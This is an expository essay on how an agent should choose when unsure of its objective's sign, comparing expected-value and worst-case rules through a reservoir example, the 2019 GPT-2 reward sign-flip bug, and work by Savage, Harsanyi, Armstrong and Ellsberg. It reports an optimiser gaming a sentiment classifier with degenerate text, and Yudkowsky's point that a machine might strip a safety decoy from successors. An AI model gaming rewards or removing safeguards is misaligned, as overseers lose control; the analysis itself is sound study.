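# Expected value or worst case: how an agent should act when it does not know the sign of its objective

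## What it means not to know the sign of an objective

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choices. Most of the theory assumes that the agent knows its objective, a function that assigns a number to each outcome, but is unsure of facts, such as how much rain will fall next month. An agent can also be unsure of its objective, because someone may have misread an instruction or typed a minus sign where a plus belonged. In the extreme case, the agent knows which quantity matters, and how much, but not whether to increase or decrease it.

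Economists and statisticians have long argued over two rules that apply here. The expected-value rule weights each candidate objective by its probability and picks the course of action with the highest average score. The worst-case rule, or maxmin, picks the course of action whose lowest score across the candidates is highest. When the candidates are exact opposites, the rules can disagree sharply. An expected-value maximiser acts on whichever objective it thinks more likely, while a worst-case agent may refuse to act at all. Judging between the rules requires a model of choice in which "the opposite objective" has a definite meaning.

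### Policies and scores

The usual model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history and involve chance, but with a single known reward function, some policy that depends only on the present state and involves no chance does as well as any other.

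Write R for the reward function, π for a policy, and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The score J of the policy is its expected discounted total:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

This sum runs over time. Grand-Clément rearranges it to run over states and actions instead, by collecting all the moments at which the same action occurs in the same state:

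$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

Here μ(s, a) is a discounted count of how often the policy takes action a in state s. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent moves from a start state to a good state or a bad one, and then always returns to the start. The good state has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0. With γ at 0.9, a policy that always reaches the good state does so at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so its discounted count there is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74. Since the reward is 1, its score is also about 4.74.

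The policy and the world determine the counts, and the reward function only weights them, so the score is linear in the reward. Doubling R doubles every score, and adding two reward functions adds their scores. Replacing R with −R changes every score J to −J. This reverses the ranking of policies, so the best policy under −R is the worst policy under R.

Grand-Clément points out that multiplying all rewards in a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the set of optimal policies. Multiplying by −1 is the simplest change that this guarantee does not cover.

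### The reservoir

Suppose an agent controls the gate of a reservoir. The owner has left an instruction about the water level, but the agent cannot tell from it whether the owner wants high water (objective R) or low water (objective −R). The scores below, written J, are totals for whole policies, not rewards for single steps.

| Policy | Score if R is true | Score if −R is true |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the level | +10 | −10 |
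| Lower the level | −10 | +10 |
| Leave the gate alone | 0 | 0 |
| Raise with probability 0.7, otherwise lower | +4 | −4 |
| Ask the owner, then do as the owner wishes | +9 | +9 |

The agent can mix its options to reach any score s between −10 and 10 under R, but it then scores −s under −R. If it first asks the owner which sign is correct, it can score 9 under either sign, which is 10 for the best option minus a penalty of 1 for asking. The penalty must be separate from R, because a penalty included in R would become a gain of 1 under −R. The score of 9 assumes that the agent reads the owner's answer correctly.

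The form of the agent's doubt depends on what it knows about the owner. If old records show that 60 of 100 such instructions meant high water, the agent can set its credence p, the probability that the true objective is R, at 0.6. This is risk, in which the agent faces a lottery with known odds. Raising the level then has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Without the records, suppose the agent can say only that p lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8. This is ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, and the range is called a credence set. Raising the level has an expected score of −4 at one end of the range and +6 at the other, so the agent does not know whether the gamble is favourable.

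Doubt about the objective also differs from doubt about the world, even when the payoffs look alike. If the agent in Grand-Clément's example is unsure which of two actions leads from the start to the good state, each action is either the best or the worst available, much as in the reservoir example. But the agent can try one and see where it ends up, and if the moves are not random, a single trial removes the doubt. The reservoir agent learns nothing about whether anyone wanted the water to rise, however often it watches the water rise. Unless it receives the true reward as a signal it can trust, only evidence about the owner can reduce its doubt.

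The two kinds of uncertainty also affect different parts of the formula for J. Uncertainty about the transition probabilities affects the counts μ in complicated ways, because a path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Uncertainty about the reward affects only the weights.

### A minus sign in the code

A programming error can give an objective the wrong sign, and a well-documented case occurred at OpenAI in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations at a time. A second network, the reward model, learned from these picks to give each continuation y of a passage x a number r(x, y). Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2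 to produce continuations with high numbers.

High numbers alone do not make good text. In one run Ziegler and colleagues used an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward and put no other constraint on the model. It produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. To prevent this the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

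$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

In this formula, ρ is the original GPT-2, π is the version in training, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Trainers still commonly add such a penalty, partly to keep the text fluent, according to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025).

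Then someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues remark that a reversed reward normally leads to gibberish, but here the bug reversed the KL penalty as well, and the model went on writing coherent text. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, even when they were cheerful. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the work, suggests that something like the cord Toyota's workers can pull to halt a production line would have let a labeller stop the run.

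Why was the text still fluent? Read literally, with one flip on r and one on the penalty, the account does not explain it. The model would then have been maximising

$$-r(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)},$$

and would have earned reward for concentrating on text to which the original GPT-2 gave almost no probability, which is to say gibberish. The outcome makes sense if "the reward" means the whole expression, penalty included. One minus sign then fell on the penalty and another on the total, and for the penalty the two cancelled:

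$$-\left(r(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}\right) = -r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by Jai and a co-writer who goes by Writer, reconstructs the incident along these lines and adds that OpenAI never published the exact details. The reconstruction fits the mathematics of the method well. Ziegler and colleagues show that, in a correct run, the ideal policy is proportional to ρ(y|x)exp(r/β), which is ordinary GPT-2 text reweighted towards what the labellers liked. Replacing r with −r reweights that text towards what they liked least.

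An agent that takes its reward function from code other people wrote has reason to keep p somewhat below 1, and the GPT-2 incident shows that a sign error can leave everything else working. GPT-2 was not itself uncertain about its sign, since nothing in the training run represented such uncertainty.

### Behaviour that fits either sign

Engineers can avoid writing a reward function by hand if they infer one from what a person does. This method, inverse reinforcement learning, needs an assumption about how well the person pursues their aims. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, bring the assumption into the open by splitting behaviour into a reward function R and a planner, here f, which turns any reward function into a policy. What an observer sees is the policy f(R). Armstrong and Mindermann then define the negative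 of a planner by (−f)(R) = f(−R). If f always finds the best policy, −f always finds the worst. It follows at once that

$$(-f)(-R) = f(-(-R)) = f(R).$$

A competent person whose objective is R and a perfectly perverse person whose objective is −R do the same thing in every situation. An observer could not tell them apart even with complete knowledge of the person's policy and the environment. If the reservoir's owner used to raise the level every spring, the owner may want high water and know how to get it, or may want low water and get it wrong every time.

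Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor does not rule out that second story, absurd as it sounds. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A program that outputs (f, R) needs only two added negations to output (−f, −R), so in any reasonable programming language the two descriptions have nearly the same complexity. An unreasonable language could avoid this result by spelling the preferred answer "0" and making everything else very long, but only because its designer had put the answer in beforehand. A preference for simplicity may even favour more absurd readings, such as a person who wants nothing and whose planner outputs the observed behaviour regardless.

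The ambiguity can also arise without a perverse planner. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house, which only one possible hand of Bob's can beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his manner, that he has the one hand that beats hers. In this hand the two objectives are exact negatives, and Alice acts sensibly under both. A different belief about Bob's cards makes her call consistent with the opposite objective, as perversity did in the general proof. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that one could find out which objective a human Alice has by watching other hands, such as one in which she knew Bob's cards. They add that reading people this way already requires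 large assumptions about normal behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues: if the true reward function could be anything within fixed bounds, then for every policy there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall. The case where the reward is either R or −R shows why. A policy's shortfall under R is the distance from its score under R up to the maximum, and its shortfall under −R is the distance from that same score down to the minimum. The two distances add up to the whole span, so at least one of them is half the span or more. In the reservoir example, the span is 20, and leaving the gate alone falls short by 10 under either sign. No policy that leaves out the owner can fall short by less than 10 under both signs.

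The agent need not set p at one half. People often read each other's aims and agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational that did not come from observation. "People further their aims more often than they defeat them" is one such assumption. It is enough to raise p above one half, but it does not settle how far above. If both readings predict every observation equally well, Bayes's rule leaves the odds between them where they started, however long the agent watches. The agent therefore faces a problem of risk if it can defend a single starting value for p, and a problem of ambiguity if it can defend only a range, which watching the owner will not narrow.

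### When part of the objective is certain

An agent is often sure of one component of its objective, A, and unsure only of the sign of another, B, so the candidate objectives are A + B and A − B. In the limiting case where A is zero, the agent is unsure of the sign of its whole objective. By linearity, a policy that scores a on A and b on B has a total of either a + b or a − b. The fee for asking the reservoir's owner is an example of a small A, because the agent loses 1 whatever the sign of B. A larger A can give the agent a reason to act even when it has no idea of B's sign, though a worst-case agent counts only the smaller of a policy's two totals.

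GPT-2's reward also had this form, with fluency as A and style as B. The team meant to train on A + B but trained on A − B. The model wrote offensive text fluently because the sign of A was known and correct. Reversing the whole objective would have produced less offensive output, because it would have ruined the text.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, turns a similar idea into a principle for designing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad abilities at or beyond the human level. Suppose designers wrote down V, an exact account of what people value, and built a machine to maximise it. That design would be close to one that maximises −V, since the two differ by a single sign. A machine with a crude or mistaken objective might kill everyone as a side effect, but to bring about something worse than death it would need information about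 what people most dread, which a complete V contains. Yudkowsky calls outcomes worse than death hyperexistential risks. Few possible designs would lead to them, so designers can reasonably hope to stay well away from them.

Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that any calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is just as close to one that gives −34, yet nobody worries about it. He thinks preventing errors may be the best anyone can do about ordinary catastrophes, because any machine powerful enough to be useful is close to a dangerous one. But fates worse than death are bad enough, and rare enough among possible outcomes, to justify also keeping the machine's design far from one that would cause them.

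One possible safeguard is to add a decoy, W, to the objective V, so that the machine maximises V + W. W rates some harmless event, such as a particular string of characters written on paper, as the worst thing that could happen. If the sign of the sum flips, the machine fills the world with copies of that string. Yudkowsky rejects the simple form of this idea because the machine would see that W is the only reason the event might ever occur, and would have a reason to leave W out of any successor it built. The GPT-2 bug suggests a further weakness, because a flip can reverse one component and spare another. If only V changes sign, the machine maximises W − V and the decoy gives no protection. Yudkowsky prefers to leave the bottom of the scale out of the machine altogether, for example by having people give the same label to death and to everything worse. A flipped version of such a machine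 would still do harm, but it could not tell the worst outcomes from other terrible ones.

The GPT-2 incident supports part of this. The reversed training run ended in explicit text because the instructions had singled out such text to be rated very low. It is less clear how far the lesson extends to more capable systems. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion prompted by the incident, one commenter replies that GPT-2's output was nowhere near the worst possible, and that a real catastrophe would need everything about the machine to be nearly perfect except for one bit. Another says that a system trained from nothing on a negated objective would most likely fail to learn at all, and puts the chance that it would kill everyone before anyone noticed below one in a million. The same commenter allows that the bug is more plausible if someone adds a goal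 to a system that is already very capable, but doubts that AI development works that way. Fine-tuning falls somewhere between those two cases. GPT-2 could already write before it was trained on the reversed reward, so the flip produced fluent text, but the training changed it gradually over many hours, during which anyone awake could have stopped it.

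## The case for maximising expected value

An agent that must act before it can learn the sign of its objective can still compare policies by their average scores. To find the policy with the highest average, it can average the reward functions once at the start and then solve a single ordinary MDP. Computing the average for each policy separately would be impractical, because even a small MDP has an enormous number of policies.

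### Averaging the rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for an agent that watches an expert and forms a probability distribution over the reward functions the expert might have. The proof depends on scores being linear in rewards. If no evidence about the objective arrives while the agent acts, a policy produces the same counts μ whichever reward function is true, so the counts can come outside the average:

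$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[J_R(\pi)\right] = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}[R(s,a)] = J_{\bar R}(\pi)$$

Here R̄ is the mean reward, the probability-weighted average of the candidate rewards for each state and action. The two sides of the equation are equal for every policy, so the policy that is best for R̄ also has the highest expected score. It also has the smallest expected shortfall, because the best achievable score under the true reward does not depend on what the agent does. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller proof that covers infinite state spaces. The proof requires bounded rewards, and either discounting or a fixed last step, so that averaging over rewards and averaging over paths can be done in either order.

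Without the condition about evidence, the algebra fails. An agent that can ask the reservoir's owner will raise the level after one answer and lower it after the other, so its counts depend on the true objective. At p = 0.5 the mean of R and −R is zero everywhere, so an agent that planned with this mean would see no point in asking, though asking is worth 9.

If an agent cannot ask whether its reward is R or −R, and assigns probability p to R, its mean reward is pR + (1 − p)(−R) = (2p − 1)R. A policy that scores J under R therefore has an expected score of (2p − 1)J.

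| Credence p | Expected score of raising | Expected score of lowering | Expected-value choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −4 | +4 | Lower fully |
| 0.49 | −0.2 | +0.2 | Lower fully |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| 0.51 | +0.2 | −0.2 | Raise fully |
| 0.6 | +2 | −2 | Raise fully |

The factor 2p − 1 affects the choice only through its sign. At p = 0.5 the agent is indifferent between all settings of the gate. At p = 0.51 it raises the level as far as it will go, for an expected gain of 0.2, while accepting a 49% chance of scoring −10. Randomising would reduce its expected score. For example, raising with probability 0.7 and otherwise lowering has an expected score of 0.08 at p = 0.51. A worst-case agent may well prefer to randomise. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions in which the worst-case rule chooses each action half the time.

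### Savage and the independence axiom

Defenders of maximising expected value argue that an agent with any other rule will make choices that fit badly with one another. This is their reply to the objection that an average seems a poor guide for an agent that will act once and score either 10 or −10. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic version of the argument. In Savage (1972), *Foundations of Statistics*, a businessman is deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and admitted that it settles a decision "all too seldom". It settles very little at the reservoir. The agent should ask the owner if it can, because asking beats leaving the gate alone under either sign. But the principle doesn't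 settle whether to raise the gate or leave it alone, because raising is better under only one sign.

Savage therefore turned the principle into more precise postulates. One of them, P2, requires that when two policies have the same result in some possibilities, that shared result make no difference to the choice between them. The worst-case rule violates P2. Suppose two policies both score −10 if −R is true, while under R the first scores 10 and the second 0. Their lowest scores are equal, so a worst-case agent is indifferent. If the shared score is +10 instead, the lowest scores are 10 and 0, and the agent prefers the first policy, although the scores under R, where the policies differ, have not changed. P2, P3 (discussed below) and four further postulates together imply that the agent acts as if it had a single probability for each possibility and maximised expected utility.

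P2 can be defended as a principle of reasoning by cases. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, show that, for an agent with a complete and transitive ranking, P2 is equivalent to the following condition. When the agent divides the possibilities into parts and compares two acts one part at a time, holding everything outside that part fixed, an act that is at least as good in every comparison is at least as good overall. Baccelli and Hartmann also report the common view that P2 is the most contentious of the requirements specific to uncertainty.

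Anscombe and Aumann's later version of the theorem makes the disagreement with the worst-case rule easier to see. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains it with two kinds of gamble, a horse race, for which the agent has no given odds, and a roulette wheel, for which it has. At the reservoir, the true sign is the horse race, and any coin the agent tosses to choose a gate setting is the roulette wheel. The independence axiom then requires, for any policies f, g and h and any positive probability α, that

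$$f \succeq g \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \alpha f + (1-\alpha)h \succeq \alpha g + (1-\alpha)h.$$

Let f be raising, g leaving the gate alone, and h lowering. A worst-case agent prefers g, whose lowest score is 0, to f, whose lowest score is −10. Now suppose the agent must follow h if a fair coin lands heads, and follows its choice of f or g if it lands tails. With f, the average score is 0 under both signs, because raising and lowering cancel. With g, it is −5 under R and +5 under −R. The worst-case agent now prefers the gamble containing f, so adding the coin has reversed its ranking, even though the coin has the same effect in both gambles. If the coin lands heads, the choice between f and g is irrelevant, and if it lands tails, the agent faces the choice it started with. An expected-value agent with p above one half prefers f both times.

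A worst-case agent can reply that the coin matters, because lowering the level is the hedge that makes raising it safe. This reply is somewhat persuasive if the agent cares about its average score under each sign before the coin lands. It is less persuasive once the coin has landed and the agent has to follow its chosen policy, because the agent must then raise the level with no hedge, which it refused to do at the start.

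An agent with an uncertain objective can violate another postulate, P3, which requires its preference between two consequences to stay the same whichever possibility is true. If the consequences are "high water" and "low water", the reservoir agent violates P3 because its preference reverses with the sign of its objective. Savage discusses a similar puzzle, in which someone must choose between a bathing suit and a tennis racket before learning whether a picnic will be near water. He solves it by describing the consequences more fully, as a refreshing swim with friends or as sitting on a beach with a useless racket. The reservoir agent can likewise treat "high water that the owner wanted" as a consequence. The theorem then still applies, but this approach assumes that the agent can compare pleasing an owner who wants high water with pleasing one who wants low water, which means both objectives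 are already on one scale.

The theorem also implies that a consistent agent will act on a single credence p, but it does not determine p. An agent that can defend only the range from 0.3 to 0.8 still has to pick a number. Savage considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable and guessed that this would be "a blind alley", though he added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question. His own test for indifference shows what is lost by ruling out incomparability. Someone who is indifferent between two acts will take whichever one comes with a small bonus. An agent with p = 0.5 passes this test, since a bonus of 0.01 for raising the level would make it raise. An agent whose expected score for raising could be anything from −4 to +6 might reasonably ignore the bonus, so its state of mind seems different from indifference.

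### Harsanyi's theorem and opposite objectives

A second argument for averaging comes from welfare economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) asked how a society should combine its members' preferences. His aggregation theorem assumes that the society and each of its members rank lotteries by expected utility. If the society also respects unanimous agreement among its members, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. If we treat candidate objectives as the members, the theorem seems to imply that an uncertain agent should maximise a weighted sum of those objectives.

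*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* similarly applies the theorem to an AI that must serve a whole population. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's proposal that such an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post argues that the AI should put everyone's utilities on a common scale and add them, because any alternative can lead it to a choice that is bad for everyone.

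With R and −R, though, no such choice exists. Whatever a gate setting loses under one sign it gains under the other, so no setting is worse than another under both. What is left of the theorem depends on which form of the agreement condition one uses, and the statement by Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, conveniently separates them:

- **Pareto indifference.** If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. This makes society's utility a weighted sum, with weights of any sign. For the reservoir, the sum aR + b(−R) is just (a − b)R. The agent must therefore care about the water level and nothing else, but may care in either direction.
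- **Semistrong and strong Pareto.** Society must go along with any preference that some members have and none oppose. In general this makes the weights non-negative or, in the strong form, positive. R and −R never agree on anything except indifference, so it adds nothing. The weights 1 and 2 are both positive, and they give −R.
- **Independent prospects.** For each member, some pair of lotteries matters to that member alone. Then the weights are unique apart from a common factor. R and −R violate this condition, because anything that matters to one matters equally to the other. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce the same function as weights of 2.6 and 2.4.

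The theorem fixes the linear form of the agent's objective but not its direction, so an agent that is 99% sure of R can maximise −R and still satisfy every agreement condition. The direction must come from p. The theorem also does not refute a worst-case agent, because it assumes that the combined preference ranks lotteries by expected utility. That assumption needs an argument like Savage's. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that deriving a version for subjective uncertainty requires some axiomatic framework for Bayesianism.

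Two criticisms of Harsanyi's theorem bear on the analogy. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society might prefer to toss a coin to decide which of two equally deserving people gets a benefit, rather than simply give it to one of them, whereas a weighted sum gives both options the same value. This objection looks much weaker when the "people" are candidate objectives, because only one of them is the owner's and the other is a misreading with no claim to a fair share of the water. Amartya Sen's criticism applies better. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount, Sen thought the theorem hardly relevant to social ethics, in part because numbers that represent someone's choices among gambles need not measure how well off that person is. For the same reason, the numbers attached to two candidate objectives need not be comparable.

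The agreement conditions constrain the agent's choice again as soon as the objectives have something in common. Asking the owner scores 9 under both signs and leaving the gate alone scores 0, so any agent that respects unanimity must prefer asking.

### An objective with an unknown error

An agent is more often given a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, than an objective whose sign is completely unknown. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Stuart Armstrong has argued in several online posts that an expected-value agent can cope with this if it accounts for everything it knows.

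In Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), the true objective is U, the proxy is V, and the error is W = U − V. The agent knows V but has only a probability distribution for W. If that distribution is symmetric, so that each possible error is as likely as its negative, the errors cancel in the average and the expected value of U is V. So an agent that maximises expected value maximises the proxy as though it contained no error. This is the case of a known component plus a component of unknown sign, with p at one half.

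Armstrong's example is a nail factory, where U is the number of real nails and V the number of straight pieces of metal. Say that a powerful agent maximising V turns out 1,000 pieces, of which 10 are nails. Then U is 10 and W is −990. The mirror-image objective, V − W, has a value of 1,990 and improves enormously as the real nails disappear. If both are equally likely, their average is 1,000, and the agent sees nothing wrong. But nobody seriously thinks that the factory's owner might want twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. People who worry about Goodhart's law believe something more specific, namely that maximising V would turn out worse than some default policy. Writing π₀ for the default and π_V for the policy that maximises V, this means

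$$V(\pi_0) + W(\pi_0) > V(\pi_V) + W(\pi_V),$$

which rearranges to

$$W(\pi_0) - W(\pi_V) > V(\pi_V) - V(\pi_0) \ge 0.$$

If an error W satisfies this inequality, −W cannot. The agent can rule out every error that fails the inequality, and the remaining errors no longer average to zero. It then maximises V plus the mean of the remaining errors, so it behaves differently. A more powerful agent can push V further, so the inequality rules out more errors. A later post, *The reverse Goodhart problem*, makes the same point that anyone who expects trouble from a proxy already knows something special about U. The post also gives a natural example of the opposite. If someone's true aim is to maximise total welfare, and the proxy is the welfare of the worst-off person, optimising the proxy can raise total welfare faster than it raises the proxy.

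Two commenters on Armstrong's post questioned how much the extra knowledge helps. One replied that the agent could find a very different policy that also has a very high V, and that the inequality would not penalise it, because W can be low on π_V without being low on that other policy. The other gave an example in which the true objective is U = x + 2y, the proxy is V = x, and x + y cannot exceed 20. At the starting point of x = 2 and y = 10, U is 22. Raising x to 10 increases U to 30, but raising x to 20 forces y down to 0, and U falls to 20. An agent that knew only that full maximisation was worse than the starting point would not know to stop at x = 10.

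Symmetry is also a stronger assumption than it looks. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* examines an agent that selects options by the sum of their true value and an error. Errors that are symmetric across all options are no longer symmetric among the selected ones, since an option may be selected because its error was large. When errors have heavy tails and are more likely than true value to be extreme, the expected true value of the selected option falls towards zero. The errors must therefore be symmetric after the agent has taken the proxy's value into account, and an agent that has searched hard for a high value of V has good reason to doubt that they are.

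Such partial corrections are impossible when the true objective is either the proxy, R, or its exact opposite, −R. If the agent learns that raising the level fully is worse than leaving the gate alone, it has learned that the true objective is −R, and it will lower the level as far as it can. It never shows the moderate behaviour that people usually hope for from an agent that knows its objective is imperfect.

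### Spreading effort, and its limits

An agent that maximises expected value can act moderately if returns diminish. Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* describes 1,005 variables that people might care about, all starting at 0. The agent knows that people care about five of them. It also knows that they care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 to invest, with diminishing returns for each variable. If its objective includes only the five known variables, it invests 200 in each, which raises each to about 14, and nothing in the others.

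Suppose the objective is the mean of all 105 variables that people care about, and each unknown variable has a one-in-ten chance of being one of them. If a variable's value is the square root of the investment in it, which fits the figure of 14, and all variables are equally easy to raise, the best plan invests about 67 in each known variable and about 0.67 in each unknown one. The value of each known variable drops to about 8, and that of each unknown one rises to about 0.8. Two-thirds of the budget goes to variables that probably do not matter, but the expected total value of the variables that do matter rises from about 71 to about 122. With linear returns, a variable with a one-in-ten chance of mattering would get nothing.

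Armstrong then makes up to 99 of the unknown variables "stiff", so that they need 40 times the investment for the same result. An agent that maximises the mean invests very little in these, which is worrying if people cannot do without one of them. In a further version, the objective is the *minimum* of the 105 variables. With a few stiff variables, the agent still gambles that none of them matters. With 40, the chance that none matters is below 2%, and the agent raises all the variables. It is still maximising expected value, even though it behaves very cautiously. This minimum is over things that people value within a single objective, whereas the worst-case rule takes a minimum over rival objectives.

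The AI researcher Abram Demski was unconvinced that uncertainty helps this much. Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), which appeared a few months before Armstrong's nail factory example, starts from the intuition that if optimising a nearly right objective is dangerous, so is optimising a weighted average of several, because the average is just another nearly right objective. The agent has little incentive to hedge, because it will still do something terrible according to one candidate objective for moderate gains under many others. A candidate's probability sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others, but does not reserve it a share of the resources. On Demski's first analysis, the true objective is guaranteed consideration only if its probability is above one half.

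Armstrong replied in the comments that this threshold holds only if the true objective is roughly linear in resources. If people lose a great deal when any key variable collapses, the agent will take care to prevent that. Demski agreed that some further assumption was needed but was reluctant to make it about resources. He preferred to look for overlap between the candidate objectives, which should agree on a lot because they all have to fit the same data about what people want.

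Demski is right about the threshold in the sign-flip case, where neither overlap nor diminishing returns offers a way out. The score under R is the exact negative of the score under −R, so there is no overlap. Diminishing returns do not help because if the gains under one sign slow down, the losses under the other slow down at the same rate, and the agent has no reason to stop partway. Armstrong acknowledges that his variables "could only go one way". Near the end of the budget post he asks what an agent should do about a variable that people may want either high or low, but he leaves the question open.

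Demski has two other objections. The first is that Bayesian guarantees usually assume that the true objective is among the candidates. This is true by definition in the sign-flip case, but a real owner may want the water at a particular level, neither high nor low. The second is that Bayesian updating does not ensure calibration if the starting probabilities are bad. Calibration means that events to which the agent gives a probability of 60%, for example, happen about 60% of the time. Demski concedes that maximising expected value is right for an agent whose probabilities capture its uncertainty exactly, but doubts that any probabilities written into a machine will do so.

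### Is the jump at one half a defect?

An expected-value maximiser switches from lowering the level fully to raising it fully when its credence p rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The switch is defensible, even though it looks absurd for such a small change in belief, because the choice hardly matters when p is near 0.5. The best expected score is 10 × |2p − 1|, which falls steadily to 0 as p approaches 0.5 and rises steadily beyond it. An agent that acts on 0.51 when the correct figure is 0.49 has an expected score of −0.2 instead of +0.2, a loss of 0.4 on a scale that runs from −10 to 10.

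Even when the choice hardly matters, the outcome still matters a great deal. If 100 such agents act on a well-founded credence of 0.51, about 51 will score 10 and 49 will score −10, for a total of about 20. Whether that small gain justifies 49 bad outcomes depends on attitudes to risk, which J as defined does not take into account. Someone who thinks the harm of a flooded valley outweighs the benefit of a full reservoir should include that in the scores, and the two objectives will then no longer be exact opposites.

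Changing the scores in this way also removes the jump. Let x be the water level, from −10 to 10, and suppose that extreme levels do some damage whatever the owner wants, so that the score is x − x²/20 if the owner wants high water and −x − x²/20 if the owner wants low water. The expected score is

$$(2p-1)x - \frac{x^2}{20},$$

which is highest at x = 10(2p − 1). At p = 0.51 the agent raises the level by 0.2, and at 0.6 by 2. The shared cost of extremes is a component whose sign the agent knows, and it is enough to turn a violent switch into a gentle slope. This answers Armstrong's open question for at least one kind of variable, and it suggests that much of the absurdity comes from the assumption that the objectives cancel perfectly. The location of the jump depends on the model too. If the scores under −R counted double, it would move from one half to two-thirds.

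The defence is weakest when the agent has no good reason for its value of p. Suppose the agent can justify only a range from 0.3 to 0.8, takes the midpoint of 0.55, and raises the level for an expected gain of 1. If the right figure was 0.3, raising has an expected score of −4 and lowering would have had +4, so the mistake reduces the expected score by 8. A credence near one half is evidence that the choice between raising and lowering matters little if it comes from thousands of past instructions, but not if the agent adopted it because it had to write down some number.

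## The case for the worst-case rule

Savage's theorem implies that a consistent agent acts on a single credence, but an agent that knows little about the owner may find any single number arbitrary. The worst-case rule lets it use a range of credences instead. The modern case for the rule grew out of thought experiments in which many sensible people refuse to act as though they had a single probability. Economists later found axioms that such people can satisfy.

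### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the other holds 50 of each. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred the known urn. If they were maximising expected value, no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn would be consistent with both preferences. Preferring the known urn for red would mean they think red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black would mean they think the same of black, but the two chances must add up to one.

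A second example tests Savage's postulate P2 directly. A single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 to $67 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33 to $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | $67 |

People very often choose bet I over II and IV over III. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. If the ball is not yellow, III pays the same as I, and IV pays the same as II. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers I to II to prefer III to IV. The worst-case rule fits the common choices if it compares each bet's lowest expected payoff across the possible mixtures of balls, which is $33 for I, $0 for II, $33 for III and $67 for IV. It does not fit them if it compares each bet's lowest prize, because every bet can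 pay nothing. Ellsberg rejected that cruder rule for this reason.

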